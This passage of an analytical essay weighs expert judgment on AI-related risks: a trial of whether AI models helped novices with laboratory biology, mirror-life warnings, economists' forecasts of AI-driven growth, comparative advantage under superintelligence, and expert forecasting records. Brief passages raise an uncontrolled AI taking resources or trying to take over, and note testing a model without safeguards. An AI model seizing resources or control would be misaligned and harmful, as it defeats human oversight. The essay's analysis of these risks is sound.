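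|---|---|---|
| Active Site's assumption when it planned the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate results in forecasting tournaments, wrongly expected the models to more than double the success rate. On this measure, people who relied on the tacit-knowledge argument would have predicted the result more accurately.

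But only nine people finished, four with the models and five without, so the result is less decisive than it looks. Suppose that, before the trial, the models seemed equally likely to make no difference or to double a participant's odds of finishing. About half of the nine should come from the group with models if they made no difference, and about two thirds if they doubled the odds. The actual split is about 2.4 times as likely in the first case, so the chance of a doubling falls only from 50% to about 30%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

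Combining all the tasks gave more information. A statistical model estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest benefit was in keeping cells alive, which 69% of participants managed with AI and 55% without. The combined analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the headline result.

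The trial also gave some evidence against the tacit-knowledge argument. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to keep cells alive, although this depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any other source, including any single AI model, so demonstrations can apparently teach some of what text cannot.

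*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) later reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. It concentrated on the task of assembling DNA, which began with choosing the right pieces from a list, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 77 eventually succeeded.

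If 56 people started correctly and 12 finished, almost four in five failed at the laboratory work. If only 29 started correctly, just under three in five failed there. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill. If perfect advice had put all 60 people who ordered materials on the right path, and 12 in 29 of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This is a rough upper limit, and the true gain would probably be smaller, since people who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench.

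### What an old trial can show about new models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices and handle badly worded questions better. That is a good reason not to apply the 5.2% to current models, but we can't infer a new figure from it, because giving a researcher the right answer doesn't show that a model can guide a beginner through eight weeks of work. OpenAI built a benchmark of everyday laboratory tasks (OpenAI, 2026) partly because charts and images chosen for scientific papers are less ambiguous than what people see in the lab.

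The trial's results for the group without AI should hold for longer than its estimate of how much AI helps. That group's performance depends on beginners, equipment and the internet, so it will change slowly. It shows that a determined novice with a stocked laboratory can learn some of the necessary skills in weeks but rarely all of them. The estimate of how much AI helps is based on models that companies have since replaced several times, and on participants who had four hours of training in using them, 40% of whom never gave a model a picture.

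The evidence from 2026 is thinner than the pace of AI progress calls for. In November the AI company Reflection published a test of its model Beam, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, gave novices material help. The test involved no laboratory work and compared the two models with each other, so even a large trial of this kind would show only whether Beam adds to any danger Kimi K3 already poses. The company also said its sample was small and included a big outlier, so the results give no good reason to conclude that the models help, but they can't show that the models don't. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

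*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a different kind of test, which OpenAI ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to plan and carry out weeks of work on three harmless organisms, and recover from its own mistakes, without human help. If AI systems could run laboratory equipment this way, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less. But the simulation assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, which few amateurs could get into, and OpenAI has not decided what result would be worrying. Separately, two experts on pandemics used a version of the model without safeguards and found it weak at thinking up new biological threats. Their finding is reassuring, but it does not cover help with known threats.

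There are stronger hints that coaching works. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found novices with AI models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. AISI's public report does not describe those studies in full, so outsiders cannot compare them with Active Site's. Outsiders should still defer to biologists on which steps beginners find hard. But a biologist who has not watched beginners use a current model is little better placed to judge how much it helps with those steps than anyone else who has read the trials.

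### Are effective altruists exaggerating?

The argument about novices is part of a wider dispute over how likely an engineered pandemic is to destroy civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord, an influential figure in effective altruism, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. One reason he gave was that biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and easier to use. The number of people able to misuse it could therefore grow thousands or millions of times larger and come to include someone who wants to kill everyone.

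Thorstad (2023) criticises this estimate in *Exaggerating the risks*. He argues more broadly that effective altruists give figures far above what specialists believe, without evidence detailed enough to justify them. He writes that specialists widely think the existential risk from biology this century is low, and that it would be reasonable for the rest of us to follow them. Having more people with laboratory skills does make some attack more likely, but it doesn't mean that any of them could end civilisation, which is much harder than causing an outbreak.

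One critic replied that Thorstad had not shown what most specialists think. The three sources the critic counted were a group of health researchers at King's College London, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other team. The first two are hardly independent, and none is a survey of the field. Another reply was that some of the specialists called such attacks very unlikely in the near future, which effective altruists can accept while still worrying about the rest of the century.

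In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist in biological risk put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.01%. Ord's estimate also covers disasters whose survivors never recover, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But deferring to the specialists would cut his estimate to perhaps a third, and deferring to the superforecasters would reduce it to almost zero. People who join a tournament about existential risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do.

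Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle. People who work on preventing pandemics often withhold their most worrying scenarios, with good reason, since publishing them might help an attacker. Sceptics are then asked to trust evidence that few specialists have seen, and Lewis's test of showing it to experts can only be done in private. Thorstad is right that outsiders should not simply accept a high risk estimate based on evidence they can't see. But they don't have good grounds for a very low estimate either, because the published arguments may not be the strongest ones.

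Another obstacle, raised in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that no AI-enabled attack on the feared scale has ever happened. Even if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance of no such attack in a century.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Nearly all life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. A bacterium made entirely from the opposite forms should work just as well internally, because its parts would fit together as ordinary parts do. Nobody has made one. Jack Szostak, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who studies how to build simple cells, said it was probably a long way off, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates between 10 and 50 years.

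Biologists wanted mirror-image molecules because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, so a drug made from them might last much longer than an ordinary one. A whole mirror cell could produce such molecules cheaply. Many researchers assumed that such a cell would be safe, because it could not digest most natural food and ordinary viruses could not infect it. A few scientists had warned since at least 2010 that an organism nothing could eat might spread unchecked, but the warning had little effect on research.

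The assumption failed when specialists from other fields examined it. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have difficulty recognising it. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror bacterium might not starve. As with the airborne spread of COVID-19, the relevant knowledge was divided among several fields. Synthetic biologists knew how someone might build a mirror cell, but immunologists and ecologists knew more about what it might do outside the laboratory.

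Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped in 2023 after studying the risks. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024, called for a broad discussion and concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala's 37 co-authors included Szostak, as well as Craig Venter and John Glass, who had helped to make the first cell controlled by a synthetic genome. Immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and specialists in preventing pandemics also signed it.

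A 300-page technical report appeared on the same day. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse write that, according to the report, mirror organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. They also stress that these risks are uncertain. Other specialists could check each step of the report's argument, which they cannot do with the secret scenarios about engineered viruses.

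Some scientists objected. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought it premature to ban something so distant and compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made mirror-image enzymes, argued that fear of mirror organisms should not hold back useful research on mirror molecules. Both objections are mainly about what to do now. Much of Zhu's is compatible with the Science paper, which sought to stop work on whole organisms and not on drugs. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because some of the tools for making large mirror molecules would also help someone build a mirror cell.

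Institutions responded quickly. In February 2025, biologists met in California to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where an earlier generation had agreed limits on genetic engineering, and many of them signed a statement against creating mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore agreed to host meetings to scrutinise the report and discuss how to respond. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, though its recommendation does not bind governments. For now, the most effective restraint may be that few laboratories have the skills to attempt a mirror cell, and leading figures in several of them have said they won't.

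### Why one argument persuaded biologists and the other did not

Some biologists changed their minds about mirror life without an experiment. They had assumed that mirror cells would be safe, but nobody had examined that assumption closely, so a careful argument could overturn it. Doubts about novices' abilities come from decades of watching trained people fail at laboratory work and from the record of real weapons programmes, so people with that experience can reasonably ask for more than an argument.

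The warning about mirror life also came from people with something to lose by it. Adamala gave up her own project, and other authors ruled out a possible use of their life's work. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for their part in the study. Warnings that AI could help terrorists often come from AI companies or from groups set up to prevent pandemics, so biologists have less reason to find them persuasive.

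Agreement about mirror cells also required people to give up less than agreement about AI would. Few people were working on mirror cells, and drug developers could continue their work without them. Millions of people already use AI models, and biologists are among those who benefit most.

The 38 signatures are weaker evidence than they seem. The signatories worked from the same report, and scientists who disagreed would not have signed, so nobody knows how a survey of biologists would turn out. The article is persuasive because specialists could vouch for each part of its argument. An immunologist who signed, for example, was endorsing a claim about immune systems, which immunologists are good at judging. Specialists are less able to judge the probability of the whole disaster, because nobody has any experience of mirror organisms to learn from.

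Experts have also revised their judgements about AI, though by less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk fell within a much narrower range once forecasters had seen Active Site's results and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double, evidently because they saw laboratory skill as just one of the obstacles facing an attacker.

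Active Site wants such trials to happen regularly (Active Site, 2026). Repeating the trial with current models would directly test biologists' tacit-knowledge argument within a few months. Mirror life can't be tested this way, because the only way to be sure what a mirror bacterium would do is to make one.

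## Should AI safety accept economists' forecasts of AI-driven growth?

Forecasts of how fast AI will make the economy grow have to rely on models and past data, because nobody can run a trial on a whole economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives forecasts ranging from 0.1% to 30% for what AI might add to annual growth over the next decade. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three. Fast growth matters to AI safety because it would give AI systems more robots, factories and data centres to work with, and leave people less time to respond.

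### Adding up the tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI-driven growth in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He divided the economy's work into tasks, estimated what share of them AI would affect within ten years, and multiplied that share by the average cost saving per task.

He started from a study that judged about 20% of work, by value, to be exposed to AI. Other research suggested that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within the decade, which left 4.6%. In experiments with early AI tools, workers had saved about 27% of labour costs, or roughly 14.4% of all costs once he counted equipment. So:

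4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much.

The multiplication works well for small changes but not for large ones. If AI did every task at no cost, the multiplication would give a gain of only 100% over ten years, or about 7% a year, although an economy in which everything was free to make would have no such limit. Acemoglu estimated what 2024-level AI could do within a decade, and he didn't expect it to transform scientific research in that time. His result is therefore compatible with explosive growth later if AI comes to do nearly all work.

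### An economy that can buy more workers

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, and gave it a 30% chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

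Both estimates draw on standard growth theory, in which new ideas are the source of lasting growth. A machine can be in only one factory at a time, but any number of factories can use the same idea. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, once AI can replace human workers:

output = *A* × *K*^*β*

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *I*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*φ*

Here *K* is the stock of machines and computers, which now includes the AI workers, *A* is the productivity that comes from ideas, and *I* is spending on research. The larger *φ* is, the faster ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The exponent *β* measures how much more the economy produces when it has more machines but the same ideas.

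In the long run, doubling research multiplies productivity, *A*, by 2^(*λ*/*φ*). One estimate for the United States puts *λ*/*φ* at about 0.32, which means a productivity gain of about 25%. If doubling the machines alone doubles output (*β* = 1), doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Output has then grown faster than the inputs, which allows an even larger increase in inputs next time. If a shortage of land or energy lowered *β* to 0.68, doubling the machines would multiply output by only 1.6, and doubling both would multiply it by 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. Growth would then be steady, and it would speed up at any higher *β*.

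If new ideas arrived without delay and *β* were 1, each doubling of the inputs would take about 80% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 10 years, the next would take 8, the one after that 6.4, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 years. In the equations, output therefore becomes infinite by then. That can't happen in reality, so the model must fail at some point, but growth could pass 30% a year before then.

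Growth doesn't accelerate now because output can buy more machines but not more people. For most of history, better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. Around 1900, richer families began having fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating. Researchers still dispute how well this theory fits the distant past, for which the data are poor. AI systems that could replace workers would restore the feedback and make it much faster, because a factory can make computers more quickly than a family can raise a child.

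Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated that growth could reach 30% a year without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Using an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, they worked out that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy that invested about 20% of its output could build AI workers fast enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing as estimated, each worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in roughly eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, so it is more convincing for office work than for building houses.

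Growth economists do not regard any of this as fringe. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, called it balanced and thought-provoking, although this praise does not show that he accepted its probability estimate. The equations come from growth economics, and economists who reject the conclusion mostly doubt that AI will replace workers in every task that matters.

### The slowest task

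Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, have developed that doubt in the most detail. They call tasks "weak links" because production needs all of them, and the scarcest one limits total output. For example, an architect with a superhuman drafting program still has to wait for the planning office to approve the plans.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, extra output from one task is worth little without more of the others. If it is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight, the general formula simplifies to:

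output = 1 ÷ (average of 1/*p* across all tasks)

Let *p* be how much of each task gets done, with every *p* starting at 1. If AI makes half the tasks infinitely productive, their 1/*p* falls to zero. The average of 1/*p* across all tasks is then one half, so output only doubles. If AI does this for nine tenths of the tasks, the average is one tenth and output rises tenfold. If it does this for all of them, output has no upper limit.

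| Share of tasks AI takes over | Output if AI does ten times as much of them | Output if AI does unlimited amounts | The same, if freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit | No limit |

The last column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the formula. When AI takes over nine tenths of the tasks, the people and equipment it frees can move to the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of it, so output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Only some people could move, since an accountant can't become a surgeon in a month, so the true figure is probably between the last two columns.

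Annual growth depends on both how large the change is and how long it takes. A tenfold rise over 30 years is growth of 8% a year, and a hundredfold rise over the same period is 17%. The hundredfold rise would have to happen in less than 18 years to average 30% a year.

Jones and Tonetti studied how automation has worked so far in American industries. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit therefore came from automating new tasks. The weakest part of the study is its measure of which tasks businesses had automated each year. Jones and Tonetti got this measure by asking ChatGPT's research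 tool, and they themselves call it "heroic".

They then projected the pattern forward. If AI continues the broad historical trend, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. These figures are not settled, because the paper is a preliminary draft. An earlier version, quoted in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), projected that AI would raise output by 4% by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

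*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts much faster growth than in these scenarios. In the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Someone can therefore accept the idea of weak links and still predict explosive growth if they expect AI to take over the last links sooner.

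A forecast of slow growth, such as 2.5%, is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe from AI. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner. Raising output requires improving nearly every link in a chain, but breaking one link can be enough to cause great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at writing software would do little for house-building or nursing, yet a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

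### Which parts economists know about

The share of tasks that AI takes over depends mostly on what AI will be able to do. Economists study how firms use a technology once it exists, but their training does not equip them to predict whether a machine will be able to run a laboratory or repair a roof in ten years. They do have expertise in how easily one task can substitute for another, how quickly workers change jobs and how long firms take to adopt new tools.

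Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States range from about 0.45 to 0.87. The formula can be applied to a case where AI does unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks and everyone it frees moves to the rest. Output then rises to 100 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.5, about 66 times if it is 0.45, and 32 times if it is a third, which is well below the usual range. If AI does only 50% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises to 4 times its original level. Within these limits, disagreement about AI's abilities changes the answer more than disagreement about the elasticity.

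Past estimates may also be a poor guide to the elasticity itself, because firms can redesign work to avoid a bottleneck, as they did when they replaced lift operators with buttons. Economists should find this argument familiar, since it resembles the one Julian Simon made against Paul Ehrlich about scarce metals.

Neither economists nor AI researchers have much special authority on regulation, which could slow AI-driven growth. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and pointed out that England failed to keep its industrial machines to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines, blueprints and skilled workers abroad despite legal bans. But this is better evidence about whether a country can stop a technology from spreading to other countries that want it than about whether hospitals and courts would choose to let AI work without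 human supervision.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about "the AI, not about the economics". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public first forecast American growth, then forecast it again assuming that AI had advanced rapidly by 2030.

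In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. They finish years of research in months or days, outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal, and run robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth for the five years leading up to 2050.

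| Group | Overall forecast | If AI advances rapidly | Range from 10th to 90th percentile in the rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave a 61% chance to at least moderate progress, in which AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. But they expected AI to change growth slowly. Their most common reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

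Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in forecasts came from each kind of disagreement. For growth around 2050, about 19% came from economists disagreeing about what would happen at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely each level was. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This is evidence against Cunningham's view, and against anyone in AI safety who thinks economists would agree with Davidson if they took AI seriously.

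The 0.3% is less decisive than it looks. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance below about 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If two economists put the chance at 7% and 20%, but both expected rapid progress to add only one point to growth, their overall forecasts would differ by just 0.13 points. If both expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the same difference in probability would move their forecasts more than three points apart.

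The scenario's wording also leaves the largest question open, because it describes AI that surpasses people at most tasks, while explosive growth depends on what happens as AI takes over the last ones. In the bottleneck example, an economy with 90% of its tasks automated has a very different future from one with all of them automated, but both fit the same scenario in the survey. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different levels of AI ability. They also suspect that the historical graphs shown in the survey drew forecasts towards past growth rates.

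The sample was also small: the team invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, of whom 69 were economists. But the results contradict the possibility that Open Philanthropy, which paid for the survey, had taken seriously in its own report. That is some reason to trust that nobody designed the questions to produce those results.

Other surveys found similar results. In a 2025 Clark Center poll of leading economists, most expected AI to raise productivity but were unsure by how much. In February 2026, a separate forecasting panel gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than Karger's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. Forecasters have been changing their views of AI faster than their views of the economy.

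Productivity figures can't settle the matter yet, because they are what either forecast would have led us to expect. Karger and colleagues put the five-year average growth of American total factor productivity at about 0.97% a year in 2025, and that of labour productivity at 1.94%. Neither rate is explosive. By comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to total factor productivity growth. But a five-year average hides recent changes, since an extra point of growth in the last year alone would raise it by only 0.2 points. Generative AI also assisted only 3.35% of working hours in 2024. If it had made those hours 50% more productive, total output would have been less than 2% higher.

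For the next few years, then, people in AI safety should move most of the way towards the economists' forecasts. Economists know a lot about delays in adopting technology, and the AI experts in the survey, who had no professional reason to play AI down, also expected growth below 10% in the rapid case. The survey is a much weaker reason to defer to economists about growth over several decades with AI that can do every job, including research. Few economists have studied that case closely, and those who have, including Jones and Tonetti, find that growth can explode once the last weak link is gone.

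### Would comparative advantage protect human livelihoods?

Some AI safety writers have also rejected the law of comparative advantage, a textbook economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) used this law to argue that people might keep well-paid work even if AI surpassed them at every task.

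In his example, a unit of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work in an hour, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor can do $200 worth of medical work in the same time. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which is less than $200. Employing the doctor therefore pays, even though the AI is five times better at the job.

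Many people reply that AI will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so using it on its least valuable tasks would still mean giving up something better. He is right that cheap AI alone would not make the law fail. But his argument requires something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, and he suggests computing power, which humans don't use.

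Yudkowsky replies by considering what happens without such a limit. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he responds to the claim that superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of other resources. He accepts the law of comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries that trade hot dogs and buns. Trade cuts the labour needed from 26 hours to 25 in the first country and from 50 to 45 in the second, even though the first is better at making both. But the arithmetic assumes that both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull things after people invented cars, but owners sent many of them to slaughter because their work no longer paid for their keep.

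Smith's own example shows how this could happen to people. Suppose the land and energy that support the doctor could instead run another unit of computing power worth $2,000 an hour. The doctor, who produces $200 an hour, could not outbid the owner of that computing power. Hiring the doctor would still produce gains, but the wage might not buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* also argues that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. According to *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

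Smith had conceded much of this in 2024. He discussed the horses, and warned that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford to eat. He thought governments would probably prevent that, and that energy was not the only limit on computing power, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion two years later, he stressed that he had described a possibility, not a guarantee. He also called for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

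He also pointed readers to a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which connects this dispute to the one about bottlenecks. In the model, as long as people do the last few tasks that AI can't, their work limits output and their wages can rise enormously. When AI takes over the final task, wages fall suddenly and steeply, though not to zero. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people's livelihoods were safe.

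Smith's argument is sound as long as people own the AI systems, governments enforce property rights, and something other than land and energy limits how much AI there can be. Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence humans do not control would not need to trade for sunlight it could take. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but he compares expecting an AI to spare that light to expecting a man with $170 billion to hand over $77 for something he doesn't want. Trade would therefore not protect people from such an AI, though his argument does not establish that anyone will build one.

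An outsider should accept the law of comparative advantage on economists' word, as Yudkowsky does. Economists can also say which assumptions it needs. But whether future AI systems would respect anyone's property depends on what those systems would want, and economists have no special knowledge of that. Smith himself still worries that AI might demand to own itself.

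## How well have experts predicted what AI would do in their own fields?

Some forecasts about AI can already be scored, unlike the economists' forecasts for 2050. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who forecast and discussed in four stages. They had incentives to be accurate and to give arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

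### What forecasters expected in 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were about MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems did so in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

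| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On a typical question, the specialists gave the true outcome about three times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the combined probabilities would be 1 in 500 for the specialists and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains most of the four results, so the threefold ratio is a safer guide to how much more to trust the specialists about AI.

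Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though it still did not beat the trend rule.

The climate forecasts suggest that specialists may have been more accurate than superforecasters about AI because they were more optimistic about technology, rather than because they knew more about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists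 0.60 million. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

These scores can't show which group is closer to right about catastrophe. In the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about the Olympiad should be less confident about when AI will reach the next milestone. But whether a very capable AI would try to take over is a different question, and nobody has a track record on it yet.

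### Virologists and their own laboratory problems

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes 322 questions, many with images, about problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. Virologists with internet access got about 22% right on questions in the areas they knew best. OpenAI's o3 got about 44% right.

The Forecasting Research Institute had recently asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI would match a top team of virologists on this test. Most of the specialists expected this after 2030 (*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025). The institute and SecureBio then compared o3 with teams of virologists and found that it already matched the best of them. Those specialists were wrong by at least five years, and partly wrong about what AI could already do, because models released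 before the survey could outscore the average virologist.

The same specialists' median forecast for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. Someone who deferred to them on both the risk and when AI would reach that level would have stayed at 0.3% when the specialists' conditional forecast already implied 1.5%. It would have been better to defer to them on the risk at a given level of AI, and to test AI to find out what level it had reached.

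The 1.5% is itself a forecast, and it depends on the assumption that a high score gives an attacker practical help. In Active Site's laboratory trial that summer, novices who used AI were no more likely to finish the work than those who didn't.

### A hypothesis that rested on failed attempts

In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, a computer has to decide whether any of the 2^*n* ways to assign true or false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some fixed *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

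In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the number of steps grows roughly as:

2^(constant × *n* log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*))

Since log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*) approaches zero as *n* grows, the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for any fixed *c*. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered.

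Specialists had known that the hypothesis was unproven. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, justified it to students on the grounds that more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force. Gasarch gave a similar reason in a note he wrote about two years before the refutation and later published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He wrote that many people had tried and failed, which was "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". He wished for a theorem that would give him a better reason.

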